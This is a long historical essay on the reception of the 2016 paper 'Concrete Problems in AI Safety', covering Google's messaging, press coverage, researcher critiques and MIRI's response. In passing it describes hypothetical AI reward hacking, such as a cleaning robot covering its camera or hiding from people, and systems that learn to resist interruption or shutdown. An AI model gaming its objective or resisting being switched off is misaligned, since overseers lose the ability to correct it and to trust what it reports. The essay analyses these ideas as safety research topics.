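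In its July newsletter, MIRI said Schmidt had criticised "the thinking behind OpenAI" earlier in the month, probably referring to these remarks. If so, the description is a little imprecise, because Schmidt was attacking the fear that had led Musk to back OpenAI. His only point about the company itself was that it was building the technology Musk feared.

Schmidt's argument about the off switch fit poorly with the "kill switch" paper, which Alphabet's DeepMind had helped to produce. Gizmodo's *This is What Eric Schmidt Thinks About AI Fears* opened with this contrast. In his rhetorical question, Schmidt assumed that turning a machine off is easy once people notice a problem, but the research was done because it might not be. He might have answered that today's machines can't resist being turned off, and he did say that the present state of the earth supported none of these scenarios.

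On 28 June, six days after Google's announcement, Schmidt took a softer line in a Fortune article, *Let's Stop Freaking Out About Artificial Intelligence* (Schmidt and Thrun, 2016). He wrote it with Sebastian Thrun, who had worked on Google's self-driving cars and was by then president of the online education company Udacity. They wrote that some voices had fanned fears of a "hypothetical dystopia", and compared these voices with people who once thought electricity too dangerous. But they called the question of doomsday scenarios "worth thoughtful consideration". They said that the right course was to get to work, and that Google was doing rigorous research on safety. Their first example was how to make sure that people can interrupt an AI system whenever they need to, which Schmidt had treated earlier in the month as something people would simply do.

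Schmidt and Thrun did not mention "Concrete Problems", and their main argument for optimism leaves out much of what the paper covers. They wrote that when one self-driving car makes an error, all the others learn from it, so the cars improve faster than human drivers. Shared learning helps prevent accidents caused by too little experience, but it does not correct a wrong objective function. If cleaning robots were rewarded for seeing no messes and one learned to cover its camera, the others would learn to do the same.

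Schmidt and Thrun, like Olah, used "hypothetical" dismissively in their Fortune article. But Olah presented long-term questions as the reason to do the research, while Schmidt and Thrun concluded that their excitement far outweighed "hypothetical, long-term concerns." Even so, the next day Crowe (2016), in *Google*, for The Robot Report, treated the Fortune article and the paper as one message from Google, although three of the paper's six authors worked elsewhere.

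Google's public position that month was fairly consistent, at least after Stockholm. People speaking for the company or its parent said that AI would do great good, that much of the alarm was hypothetical, and that engineers should work on safety anyway. Readers who saw "Concrete Problems" as part of that position had some reason to read it as a rebuke, though the paper is gentler than the announcement and much gentler than Schmidt's remarks.

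Google's reasons for taking this position are less clear. It had an obvious interest in calming people down, and Gizmodo reported that Musk had recently hinted that Google was the only AI company that worried him. But people who sincerely thought the alarm was overblown would have written much the same things. There is no sign that Schmidt had read the paper, or that anyone told Olah what to write. The research can hardly have been a response to the Stockholm remarks, since six people at four institutions are unlikely to have written a long technical paper in two weeks.

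It is also unclear why OpenAI's post left out Google's criticism of speculation. Christiano and Brockman may have disagreed with it, or they may have omitted it because it did nothing to attract researchers. Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI, had also done as much as anyone to spread the kind of talk that Google's post called speculative.

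## How the news covered it

Reporters began writing about "Concrete Problems" on the day it came out. At least nineteen news articles and blog posts about it are still available, a few only as reposts. Most describe it as a Google paper about household robots, and several joke about killer machines.

### How it became Google's paper

Eighteen of the nineteen headlines survive. Sixteen of them name Google, and none names OpenAI, Stanford or Berkeley. The articles themselves often credited the work more fairly. New Atlas (*Google highlights five main safety concerns surrounding AI*), eWeek, The Robot Report (Crowe 2016, *Google's Top 5 AI Safety Concerns*) and Digital Trends (Jones, *Google raises 5 safety concerns for the future of artificial intelligence*) all listed the four institutions. MIT Technology Review was the most exact, naming Olah and Amodei as coauthors, "with contributions from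 others" at the four institutions.

Eight of the nineteen articles named no institution except Google. Popular Science's *Google Has A List Of The A.I. Behaviors That Would Scare It* presented the whole list as Google's fears. Boing Boing's *Cataloging the problems facing AI researchers* credited "a group of Google AI researchers and some colleagues", without saying where the colleagues worked. *Google Identifies Five Potential Robot Safety Problems* (2016), from the small blog Science Space Robots, named the two universities but not OpenAI.

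Reporters had fair reasons to put Google first. The two lead authors worked there, and OpenAI wrote that Google Brain had led the research. Google was also the name most readers knew, and the "kill switch" story had just put it in the news. But when the criticism of speculation comes from Google alone, it sounds more like a company defending its products than like advice about method from researchers at four institutions, including one that Musk had co-founded out of fear of AI.

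The exception was *Breaking Down Problems with A.I. Safety*, an article on Dice, a jobs site for technology workers. It opened with OpenAI and introduced Google Brain as "colleagues". It also listed the five problems in OpenAI's order, which starts with safe exploration. The fourteen other articles that listed all five used the order of the paper and of Google's post.

Reporters also borrowed from one another. Times News' *5 key issues in robot safety according to google researchers* (2016) credited The Verge, a technology site, with a remark about Google's stake in robotics. The Verge's article, which survives as a repost, Tech Lighting News' *Google's AI researchers say these are the five key problems* (2017), shows that Times News borrowed more than that remark. Olah's robot knocks over a vase. The Verge changed the vase to a bookcase, and Times News then wrote "a vase or bookcase". Gizmodo's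 *Google's AI Safety Rules Are Way More Boring Than Asimov's* and PhoneArena's *Google announces 5 safety rules for its artificial intelligence development* both credited CNET, Jones credited Recode, and Popular Science credited Digital Spy. Some of the nineteen articles were therefore probably not based on a separate reading of the paper.

### From the office to the home

Amodei and colleagues used an office-cleaning robot as an example "for concreteness", but expected similar problems in other kinds of AI. They also gave examples that don't require a robot, such as a program that gives a wrong medical diagnosis with high confidence and one that overloads a power grid because it wrongly detects a shortage.

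The Verge's article opened with a helpful house robot that might accidentally "skewer its owner with a knife", which is more violent than anything in Olah's post. It described the five problems as meant for any AI agent that will control a robot. Engadget's *Google's AI fears are adorably mundane, for now* also limited the danger to robots, saying that a robot trying new things can kill someone, "unlike software", though the power grid example suggests that software can kill people too.

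The technology site ExtremeTech went furthest in using household examples, in an article that survives as CyberCureMe's *Google researchers tackle AI and robotics safety* and that PC Magazine (2016) printed in its August issue. The writer doubted that many people would buy an industrial cleaning robot and use it at work, so replaced the paper's factory example with ones from the home. A robot trained on one family's habits might mistake a baby's toys for a pet's, or a laundry hamper for a diaper pail. The article then described a new video from Boston Dynamics, a robot maker that Google owned, in which a robot of about 60 pounds loads a dishwasher and slips on banana peels. These are good examples of distributional shift, and perhaps easier to picture than a factory floor, but they leave out AI systems that aren't robots.

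Several reporters also wrote about the robot as if it had feelings. The Verge imagined one that makes a mess so that it can "feel the pleasure" of cleaning it up. Popular Science found "the possibility of deceit" in the paper and joked about robots taking two-hour lunch breaks. CIOL's headline was *Google researching on how to build an honest robot*. But a robot that learns to hide from people has only found a way to score better, and it needn't dislike work. Describing the cleaning robot in terms of pleasure and deceit makes it seem more like the rebellious machines of fiction, which have motives of their own.

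### Asimov's laws

Six of the nineteen articles compared the list with the Three Laws of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's fiction. Under these laws, a robot must not harm a human, must obey orders, and must protect itself, in that order of priority.

Several outlets compared the paper to Asimov's laws of robotics and presented its research questions as instructions. ITPro's *Read Google's five rules for human-friendly AI* described Google's rules as "superseding" Asimov's, and PhoneArena also called them rules in its headline. Fast Company, in an article that survives as DIY Drones' *Google creates its own laws of robotics*, called them "if not laws, then guidelines". The Verge made the same comparison but correctly noted that "these are questions, not answers".

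A rule assumes that the robot can be told what to do, and most of the paper is about why that is difficult. To train a robot to follow Asimov's first law, for example, a company has to write an objective function that counts injuries, and a robot that counts them with its camera can cheat just as it could with messes. Amodei and colleagues cite a proposal from more than twenty years earlier that researchers look for ways to formalise the first law. Android Authority's *Google outlines some key ways to keep an AI from taking over* made better use of Asimov than most by pointing out that his stories are about how simple restrictions go wrong.

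Under the DIY Drones repost, one commenter saw the supposed laws as an exercise of power, predicting that Google would use them to decide what people could build with its tools. Another cited Hawking and predicted that robots would get rid of humans or put them in museums. The article they were discussing is about vases, mops and mud. A few commenters on a hobby site can't represent the public, but they show that readers could bring up a machine takeover even when the article didn't mention one.

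### The articles compared

In the table, "yes" under "Contrast with doomsday" means the writer contrasted the paper's problems with a machine takeover or similar disaster. "Linked" means the writer presented the problems as part of that danger, or the research as a response to it. The "speculative" sentence is Olah's remark that most previous discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative". A dash means the surviving copy lacks the item.

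| Outlet | Date (2016) | Headline | Contrast with doomsday | "Speculative" sentence | Co-authors' institutions | Outside expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Technology Review | Day of release | — | Yes | Quoted | All | Etzioni |
| The Verge (Tech Lighting News) | By 23 June | Google's AI researchers say these are the five key problems for robot safety | Yes | No | None | None |
| Engadget | 23 June | Google's AI fears are adorably mundane, for now | Yes | No | None | None |
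| Gizmodo | — | Google's AI Safety Rules Are Way More Boring Than Asimov's | Yes | No | None | None |
| New Atlas | — | Google highlights five main safety concerns surrounding AI | Yes, mildly | No | All | None |
| The Robot Report (Crowe) | 24 June | Google's Top 5 AI Safety Concerns | Yes | Quoted in part | All | None |
| Science Space Robots | 22 June | Google Identifies Five Potential Robot Safety Problems | Yes | Quoted | Universities only | None |
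| Android Authority | — | Google outlines some key ways to keep an AI from taking over the world | Linked | No | None | None |
| ITPro | — | Read Google's five rules for human-friendly AI | Linked | Quoted | All | None |
| eWeek | 23 June | Google Researchers Explore Ways to Ensure Safety of Future AI Systems | Linked | Quoted | All | None |
| ExtremeTech (CyberCureMe) | — | Google researchers tackle AI and robotics safety, prevent future toasters from killing us … | Linked | No | None | None |
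| PhoneArena | — | Google announces 5 safety rules for its artificial intelligence development | Linked | No | All | None |
| Popular Science | — | Google Has A List Of The A.I. Behaviors That Would Scare It Most | Linked | No | None | None |
| Boing Boing | 22 June | Cataloging the problems facing AI researchers is a cross between a parenting manual … | No | No | None | None |
| Dice | 22 June | Breaking Down Problems with A.I. Safety | No (Skynet jokes) | No | OpenAI only | None |
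| Times News | 23 June | 5 key issues in robot safety according to google researchers | No | Paraphrased | All | None |
| Fast Company (DIY Drones) | — | Google creates its own laws of robotics | No | No | None | None |
| Digital Trends (Jones) | — | Google raises 5 safety concerns for the future of artificial intelligence | No | No | All | None |
| CIOL | — | Google researching on how to build an honest robot | No | Quoted | All | None |

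Seven writers made the contrast, six linked the two, and six did neither. Some were hard to classify. Popular Science, for example, called a robot takeover an abstract, science-fictional idea, then added "but Google has actually compiled a list", and it's not obvious whether this makes the takeover sound more or less likely.

Seven of the nineteen articles used Olah's sentence, but only three of those also contrasted the cleaning robot with doomsday. Four other articles made the contrast without using the sentence. This suggests that Google's wording was not the main reason reporters made the contrast, but the evidence is weak because there were few articles and some were copied from others.

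The sample is also missing Bloomberg's coverage, which MIRI's July newsletter lists, and the CNET, Recode and Digital Spy reports that other outlets credited. All nineteen articles are in English, and nearly all come from the technology and science press.

### The contrast with doomsday

MIT Technology Review began by asking whether machines could threaten humanity. It called this question fashionable in parts of Silicon Valley, though hard to reconcile with the "glitchy virtual assistants of today", and reported that some AI experts thought such speculation was harming their field. It said Google was trying to "carve out a middle way", which is close to Olah's own position. The magazine also asked an outsider, Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, who welcomed the approach. A reader would conclude that Google had joined the debate about dangerous AI on stricter terms, rather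 than telling others to stop speculating.

New Atlas made the mildest contrast, writing that it was "not just the apocalyptic robot uprising" that people needed to worry about. With this wording, it added a robot knocking over a vase to the list of worries but kept the uprising on it.

Engadget told its readers to put away their plans for underground bunkers. It reported that the researchers' main worry was "not a robot revolution" but practical problems caused by sloppy design. This description fits most of the paper's examples but fits reward hacking badly, since reward hacking can happen to careful designers too. The headline limited its reassurance to "for now", and the article closed by suggesting that Musk and Hawking would agree with the researchers about the harm small accidents could do.

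Gizmodo's writer joked that "for some strange reason" the researchers had chosen a cleaning robot as their example and not "a sentient superintelligence that wants to enslave us". The joke depends on readers expecting a paper on AI safety to be about enslavement, as they might well have after the "kill switch" headlines, which MIRI (2016) described as "often hyperbolic". Gizmodo suggested that Schmidt's low opinion of AI fears might explain the choice. A simpler explanation is that a cleaning robot is familiar and can illustrate all five problems.

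The Verge argued against the alarm at greater length. After a joke about stopping "Terror-Bots" from killing people in their sleep, it said it was "fine" for Musk and Hawking to raise awareness, but claimed, without citing a survey, that most computer scientists thought the dangers they described were "far, far away". In a subheading, it told readers they could worry about sentient AI if they liked, but "problems like these are more immediate". The article also attributed to Google's blog the view that practical challenges are the real safety risks. Olah had not written that. He had called the five problems minor today, which is nearly the opposite of immediate. They might still arrive sooner than a sentient machine, but he did not compare the two.

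The blogger behind Science Space Robots called the problems in the paper "far more urgent" than the worry that AI might wipe out humanity, but predicted that engineers would solve most of them before the robots reached people's homes, because nobody would buy a robot that covered its eyes to avoid seeing messes. That is probably true when the owner can see the dirty floor, but the argument is less reassuring for systems whose cheating is hard to notice.

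### The other readings

Android Authority treated the paper as an extension of the worry about superintelligence more plainly than any other outlet did. It tied the five problems to what Bostrom calls the "control problem", which is how people could control a machine more intelligent than they are. The article suggested that Google had been "careful" to give harmless examples when a failure could mean "existential catastrophe". In its account, avoiding side effects covered both a robot knocking over a vase and an AI turning the whole solar system into a computer for calculating the digits of pi.

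This captures the likeness between the cleaning robot and Bostrom's paper-clip machine, which people who joked about mops missed. But the article also said the five problems had to be solved "before it's safe to move ahead" with general-purpose AI. Amodei and colleagues proposed experiments and called for more research, but did not make solving the problems a condition for further progress.

ITPro claimed that the rules would help developers avoid a "singularity in which robots rule over humankind". (A singularity here is a point at which machine intelligence grows beyond human control.) The article then quoted Olah's complaint about speculation, without noting any tension between the two. ExtremeTech's account was more sensible. The version on CyberCureMe described the earlier research as being about a kill switch, and the new paper as being about how to avoid needing one.

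Boing Boing took neither side on an AI doomsday and compared the paper to parenting manuals and management books, because parents and managers also have to get good behaviour from someone they can't watch all the time. Its best example was the American mortgage crisis. Brokers earned commissions for selling loans, so they sold them to people who could not repay, which the article described as reward hacking. Parents face the problem of safe exploration when they let children learn from the consequences of their actions but protect them from lasting harm. The article also found it ironic that people want self-driving cars because human drivers are irrational and inattentive, yet the old difficulties of managing humans return as soon as the machines make a little progress.

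CIOL drew a similar comparison with financial regulators, who want firms to pursue their own goals without subverting the rules. Both comparisons show that a badly chosen target can do enormous damage even without superintelligence. They also make the technical task look more familiar than it is, because a child already knows that breaking furniture is bad and a broker knows that fraud is illegal, while the robot in the paper starts with only its score.

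### What reporters left out

Five of the nineteen articles repeated some version of the paper's claim that the problems it described would grow with AI's capabilities. Boing Boing and Crowe used Olah's shorter version, about minor issues that will matter for future systems. Jones wrote that the problems would be increasingly important in the long term. Only eWeek and New Atlas connected the change to the machines themselves, and eWeek wrote that the problems would matter more "as machines get smarter".

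New Atlas then reported that the issues are "relatively easy to overcome" with today's technology, which is a stronger claim than the paper's remark about ad hoc fixes. New Atlas wrote this even though it had reported a few paragraphs earlier that the researchers thought reward hacking would be hard to solve completely.

Without the claim about growth, readers have no reason to connect a knocked-over vase with a superintelligence, and the paper looks like a list of household accidents. Engadget and CIOL gave the same impression by quoting selectively. Both quoted the researchers on small-scale accidents and the loss of trust they could cause, but neither mentioned the larger accidents that the paper's conclusion also discusses.

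Most of the articles also left out the paper's definition of an accident; only New Atlas and ExtremeTech printed it. The others used the word loosely or not at all, so their readers could not know that the definition set no upper limit on the harm.

### Where the rebuke came from

Three of the nineteen articles, those by The Verge, Science Space Robots and Crowe, presented the paper as a rebuke to people who worry about superintelligence. Engadget and Gizmodo came close, mostly in jest. Even those three treated the worry as premature or overblown, and none described the researchers as believing superintelligence was impossible.

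Reporters did not get the rebuke from the paper's own text. Some had evidently opened the paper, since about half of the articles contain details found in it but in neither company's announcement, such as a robot that hides from people or washes pets with soap. But none of the nineteen articles quoted the paper's passage about "extreme scenarios", the closest it comes to criticising Bostrom.

Crowe took the rebuke from Google's post and made it harsher. He began with "doom-and-gloom conversations about the future of the human race", then reported that Google believed "most of those conversations" had been hypothetical and speculative. Olah had written about previous discussion of "possible AI safety risks", without mentioning the human race. Crowe's reading is a natural one, but he added the doom and gloom about humanity's future himself. The blogger at Science Space Robots judged the problems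 more urgent before quoting Olah in support. The Verge's reporter came up with the ranking in that article, though the article credited it to Google's blog. The writers at Engadget and Gizmodo also came up with their own jokes.

ITPro attributed Olah's sentence to the paper, although he wrote it in a post on Google's blog. The article did not present the paper as a rebuke, but the error made the paper easier to read as one. Anyone who relied on the article would have believed that six researchers at four institutions, rather than Olah alone, had dismissed most earlier discussion of AI safety.

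## How machine learning researchers responded

Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, was the only outside expert quoted in the nineteen news articles. He told MIT Technology Review, "It's the right people asking the right questions," but said only that time would tell about the right answers.

Etzioni had previously criticised talk of AI's dangers as too vague for scientists or engineers to engage with productively. Amodei and colleagues made much the same complaint about speculation in their paper. Etzioni thought their scenarios were specific enough for real research, but he was not sure the experiments would be useful.

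He partly conceded the claim about research in Ng's Mars remark, but not the forecast, so his welcome for the paper doesn't show that he thought superintelligence a serious risk. "The right people" might have been a criticism of the philosophers who had been asking the questions until then, or it might equally have been plain praise for the paper's six authors.

A few remarks from the head of one laboratory are weak evidence of how a whole field responded. Amodei told Conn that the field had responded well, but he was judging the reception of his own paper. The other dated reactions are too few, and come too often from software engineers, to show what most machine learning researchers thought.

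### Approval and silence

In July 2016 the software engineer Bryan Pendleton recommended "Concrete Problems" on his blog as a rare technical paper that was relevant, illuminating and readable. He called it "a paper about debugging" and did not mention superintelligence. He found it refreshing after the theory-heavy machine learning papers he was used to, and he particularly liked that it proposed experiments. The passage about the robot and the bleach stayed with him, and he took it as an old lesson about relying on metrics.

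Adrian Colyer, who summarised computer science papers for practitioners on his blog, covered the paper in 2017. "There's no sensationalism here," he wrote, and he thought that being aware of what might go wrong was a valuable first step. Unlike most reporters, he quoted the sentence about the problems becoming more important as AI advances. But he left out the passage about extreme scenarios, so readers wouldn't have learned from his post that anyone had connected these problems with superintelligence.

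Colyer also went through the proposed remedies. One was to prevent side effects by penalising an agent for having too much influence over its surroundings. Empowerment, one measure of influence, expresses in bits how much the agent's choice of actions determines what happens next. A button that cuts the power to a million houses counts as one bit, because the agent can only press it or not press it. The switch on a desk lamp also counts as one bit, so the measure treats the two as equal. Amodei and colleagues had pointed out this problem themselves, and Colyer passed it on as one of the "gotchas".

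Later readers sometimes thought the paper addressed a different subject from Bostrom's. In January 2021 one reader wrote in published notes that he found the long-term risk in *Superintelligence* and similar books compelling, but that this paper dealt with AI safety "in current times", and he quoted the extreme scenarios passage as evidence. He thought both dangers were real and that the paper addressed one of them, so he treated it as neither a rebuke to Bostrom nor an extension of his work. Undated course notes from Simon Fraser University come close to treating it as a rebuke. They introduce the paper with the claim that the paper-clip story strikes many people as far-fetched, whereas real safety problems arise in systems that exist today.

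Safety engineers on the SystemSafety mailing list seem not to have responded to the paper. On 24 June 2016 Chuck Petras, an engineer at an American maker of equipment for power systems, sent the list the Dice article and a link to the paper. The list's *June 2016 Archives by date* (2016) shows no reply under that subject in the last six days of the month. Members had discussed how many miles of driving would demonstrate that an autonomous vehicle is reliable, so they had some interest in the general subject. They may have replied privately or in July, and a lack of replies to one email is weak evidence of what they thought of the paper.

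According to an attendee's *Notes on the Safety in Artificial Intelligence conference*, speakers wanted more rigorous hazard analyses of AI systems, but the general belief was that long-term safety, including whether humans could control AIs, was not a serious issue. The conference was probably the White House workshop that Petras had also told the mailing list about that June. The notes give one person's impression of the conference, not of "Concrete Problems". But anyone who believed long-term safety was not a serious issue could still have welcomed the paper.

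The word "accident" made it easier for researchers to support the work while thinking only of familiar safety problems. A commenter on *An intervention to shape policy dialogue*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected to the phrase "AI accidents" for this reason. The commenter wrote that AI researchers already worried about accidents in a narrow sense, and might support preventing "AI accidents" because they were thinking of something like safe self-driving cars. People worried about Bostrom's scenarios would get "fewer funny looks", the commenter argued, but only by muddling two issues. Pendleton fits the commenter's description of researchers fairly well, since he began his post with Tesla's cars, Amazon's delivery drones and high-frequency trading.

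### Cars, films and cancer

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe, of the AI Now Institute at New York University, made the most direct criticism of the paper's idea of an accident in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*. They posted it in January 2024 but probably wrote it several years earlier, since the newest works they cite are from 2020.

They compared three of the problems with real cases. For the first, safe exploration, they chose cars that companies were developing on public roads. A Tesla Model S with Autopilot on crashed fatally into a truck near Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016. The last message on the SystemSafety list that June was about regulators investigating a Tesla crash, very probably this one. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Reporters concentrated on the engineering. Tesla's software had not distinguished the white side of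 the truck from the sky, and Uber's had not identified a pedestrian who was crossing outside a crosswalk.

Raji and Dobbe replied that both products were effectively in public testing, so everyone should have expected such failures. They were more interested in why nothing stopped the failures from killing people. Uber had put a human operator in the car, but she was looking at her phone. Managers could review operators' behavior afterwards but rarely did. The National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture".

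The Tesla driver could have taken control at any moment but did nothing. The board found that he had relied too much on the automation, and that the car's way of checking his attention, by monitoring how he handled the steering wheel, did not work well. Raji and Dobbe call his ability to override the car "safe interruptibility". Orseau and Armstrong were concerned with systems that learn to resist interruption, which the car had not done, so the term does not quite fit. Still, the crash counts against Schmidt's argument about the off switch, because the driver could have stopped a dangerous machine and didn't.

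Raji and Dobbe's example of a side effect is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations. It exposed private viewing records, and customers sued. Raji and Dobbe say that people who control a system may knowingly put their own interests above other people's. A designer who overlooks a vase might welcome a general penalty for disturbing the room, but a company that profits from a side effect has no reason to add one. Some harms also occur before the system does anything, so a penalty on the finished system's actions can't prevent them. Raji and Dobbe mention badly paid workers who label disturbing images, the millions of faces that developers collect for facial recognition, and the energy that large models use.

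Their case for scalable oversight is weaker. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years on a tool that used IBM's Watson system to recommend cancer treatments. Privacy laws kept patient records from the developers, so they trained the tool on official guidelines and journal articles instead. Then regulators approved a new drug based on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. The guidelines for lung cancer changed, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations.

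Raji and Dobbe write that the programme shut down as a result, but they date the drug to 2018 and cite a 2017 article for the shutdown, so the drug can't have been the cause. They also report that no physician trusted the tool enough to use it on actual patients. The programme was an expensive failure, but it is hard to call it an accident if nobody used the tool on a patient. Amodei and colleagues had argued that systems that only make recommendations usually have limited potential to cause harm, and the Watson case, if anything, supports that argument.

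Raji and Dobbe concluded from these cases that researchers should study errors in engineering practice as well as flaws in theory, and consider everyone a system affects as well as its designer's intentions. They also wanted lists of problems to come from real cases, because "a theoretical or speculative model can only go so far". Amodei and colleagues had made a similar complaint about discussions of superintelligence. Etzioni and Colyer thought the imaginary cleaning robot was grounded compared with Bostrom's scenarios, while Raji and Dobbe thought it was abstract compared with crash investigations. Raji and Dobbe did not discuss superintelligence.

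### Looking further back than the last mistake

Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, who worked on AI policy rather than machine learning, made a broader objection in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), which does not mention "Concrete Problems". They criticized the habit of dividing all risks from AI into accidents and misuse, arguing that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, which is either a system that behaved in an unintended way or a person who used it badly.

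Zwetsloot and Dafoe gave the example of Europe's railways before the First World War. On one account, which historians dispute, interlocking timetables helped to cause the war by forcing governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. If so, the railways did great harm even though the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe called such risks structural. To identify them, they suggested asking whether it would have made much difference if one person had acted differently, for example if an engineer had been more careful. If not, the main cause is probably the situation in which people were acting.

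If AI helped a country find its rival's hidden nuclear missiles, the rival might feel pressure to fire first in a crisis, even if no AI system malfunctioned or took part in the fighting. Competition can also affect how AI is designed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrated this with the same Uber crash that Raji and Dobbe later used.

In their account, the car detected the woman early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but Uber's engineers had deliberately disabled the emergency brake. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. This doesn't necessarily contradict the reports that the software failed to identify a pedestrian, since a car can detect an object without recognising it as a person. But it changes the lesson, because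 the emergency brake would still have been off even if the software had been trained to recognise pedestrians better.

The crash is an imperfect example of a structural risk because, by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's own test, one engineer who insisted on leaving the brake on might have saved the woman's life. Their case is stronger for the industry as a whole, since another engineer under the same pressure might also have turned the brake off. They wanted regulation and legal liability to change those pressures, and they wanted historians and social scientists to join the engineers already studying accidents.

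### Who gets the blame

In February 2025, Dobbe, by then at Delft University of Technology, returned to the subject in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a response to the *International AI Safety Report*. In the report, 96 experts wrote that malfunctions can cause "unintended harm" even when users mean no harm. Dobbe objected that this wording focuses on the wrong people's intentions. Ordinary users can't be expected to foresee a malfunction, but once developers know that a kind of failure happens, they can foresee it, and he thought they should be responsible for preventing it.

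The LessWrong discussion *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* raises a similar complaint, that harm from negligence is neither misuse nor really an accident. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, partly disagreed. He wrote that when a company has released a product, "accident" seems to him to assign blame. For example, people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents, and they blame Boeing. In his view, "structural" is the word that suggests nobody in particular was at fault. He agreed that "accident" sounds blameless in situations that don't involve releasing a product.

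Shah's answer shows that the critics disagreed with one another. Dobbe wanted to hold developers responsible, while Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted to examine the pressures on individuals rather than the individuals themselves. A company with a bad safety record might prefer Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural account to the word "accident".

In their introduction, Amodei and colleagues defined accidents to include those caused by carelessness, which might well describe Uber's management. The definition in their overview fits the Uber crash less well because it requires unexpected results, and Raji and Dobbe's main point was that people should have expected the failures.

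### The paper's own reply

Amodei and colleagues had anticipated part of the criticism. They wrote in the introduction that they "strongly support work on privacy, security, fairness, economics, and policy", and that accidents were "another class of problem". They did not claim that accidents and misuse cover every risk, so Zwetsloot and Dafoe's objection applies less to them than to people who later sorted every risk into those two categories. The Netflix lawsuit was about privacy, and the pay of people who label images is partly a question of economics, so a paper on accidents can reasonably leave both to other work.

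"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also considers people other than the designer. It describes avoiding side effects as a stand-in for its real goal, avoiding "negative externalities", or harms to other people. If everyone likes a side effect, there is no need to avoid it. One remedy the paper discusses is for an agent to learn what the people around it want and avoid harming their interests. This assumes that whoever builds the agent wants it to respect those people, an assumption Raji and Dobbe questioned.

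The reply works less well for the Uber crash. If accident researchers study the software and policy researchers study the company, both groups may miss that engineers switched off a brake to impress an executive. But Raji and Dobbe's cases don't show that the technical work is useless. A car that recognised the woman and braked would have saved her even though the operator was looking at a phone.

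People can use the word "accident" and still pay attention to policy. In *AI Accidents*, a brief for policymakers from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Arnold and Toner (2021) used the word to describe failures of fragile machine learning systems in hospitals, power plants, weapons and elsewhere, and argued that governments could help reduce the risk.

### How much "safety" should cover

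Some safety engineers had the opposite worry, that AI researchers were using "safety" too loosely. In *AI and safety*, a message to the SystemSafety list, Ladkin (2018) commented on a description of AI safety from a researcher's website. Its list of medium-term problems resembled that of "Concrete Problems" and included unwanted side effects, supervising reward-based learning, and systems that meet unfamiliar conditions. Ladkin, a professor at Bielefeld University, complained that nothing in the description connected these problems to injury or damage, which safety normally means avoiding. He wondered whether AI researchers were really talking about reliability, and said safety engineers had been pointing out this confusion for three decades.

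Dobbe explains the difference with two examples. A facial recognition system can be very accurate and still do serious harm if someone uses it to persecute people. A weather model that pilots rely on can be wrong without endangering a flight, because pilots get new measurements and train for sudden changes. He concludes that safety is a property of the whole system of people and machines, and that testing a model alone cannot establish it.

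Ladkin's objection doesn't apply to the definition in "Concrete Problems", which requires harm, but it is stronger against some of the examples. Few safety engineers would call the advertising program with the broken feedback loop unsafe, even though it has a fault.

Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, traced how the meaning of "safety" had widened. They started from a common definition in safety engineering, which is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They argued that in AI the term had spread to milder harms, such as those to mental wellbeing, and to new kinds of harm, including systemic injustice and speculative long-term risks to human existence. They saw benefits and drawbacks in this, and declined to say whether it was progress overall. A broken vase and a wet mop in an electrical outlet are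 ordinary safety problems under their starting definition, while the injustices that concerned Raji and Dobbe and the catastrophe that concerned Bostrom belong to the later, wider meaning.

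## How MIRI, Open Philanthropy and the long-term risk community responded

In its July 2016 newsletter, MIRI called "Concrete Problems" "a very promising new AI safety research agenda". It gave no reasons for the praise, which took up half a sentence in a list of links. Still, MIRI had more cause than most readers to take offence, since Amodei and colleagues had listed MIRI under "Futurist Community" and called its work more philosophical than theirs. Later that month, MIRI published its own research agenda and explained how it thought the two agendas fitted together.

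### Two places to start

On 27 July MIRI announced "Alignment for advanced machine learning systems", a list of eight research problems. In the announcement, MIRI compared this list with "Concrete Problems" and with its 2014 agenda, which was mostly about the mathematical theory of reasoning and decisions.

MIRI summed up its 2014 agenda as "start with the least well-understood long-term AI safety problems", because these probably need the most work and are most likely to change how researchers see everything else. It thought "Concrete Problems" instead began with the long-term problems "most applicable to systems today", because these are easiest to connect to what AI researchers already do. MIRI placed its new agenda between the two.

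Both principles are about long-term problems. On this account, MIRI and the six authors wanted to solve the same problem but differed about where to start, so MIRI read the paper as an extension. MIRI supported this reading by quoting the sentence about risks "both short- and long-term". The summary is a little one-sided, because Amodei and colleagues also thought small accidents were worth preventing for their own sake, and someone who cared only about factory robots could work on all five problems. But Olah had also described the five problems as long-term research questions in a post on Google's blog.

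In its agenda post, MIRI doesn't respond to the paper's complaint that talk of superintelligence can be needlessly speculative. MIRI may have thought the complaint was about newspapers, or seen no point in arguing with people it hoped to work with.

### What MIRI had decided before June

MIRI's July announcement could look like a reaction to the paper. A little over five weeks after "Concrete Problems" appeared, MIRI had a machine learning agenda, was giving it half its research time, and had removed "superintelligence" from the title of its older agenda.

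MIRI (2016) announced its machine learning programme on 4 May, in *A new MIRI research program with a machine learning focus*. This was 48 days before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came out, so the programme could not have been a response to its publication. The announcement included all eight problems in MIRI's machine learning agenda, some under slightly different names. Half of MIRI's team was to spend most of its time on them for at least a year, and the rest on the existing agenda. Open Philanthropy also dates the machine learning agenda to May.

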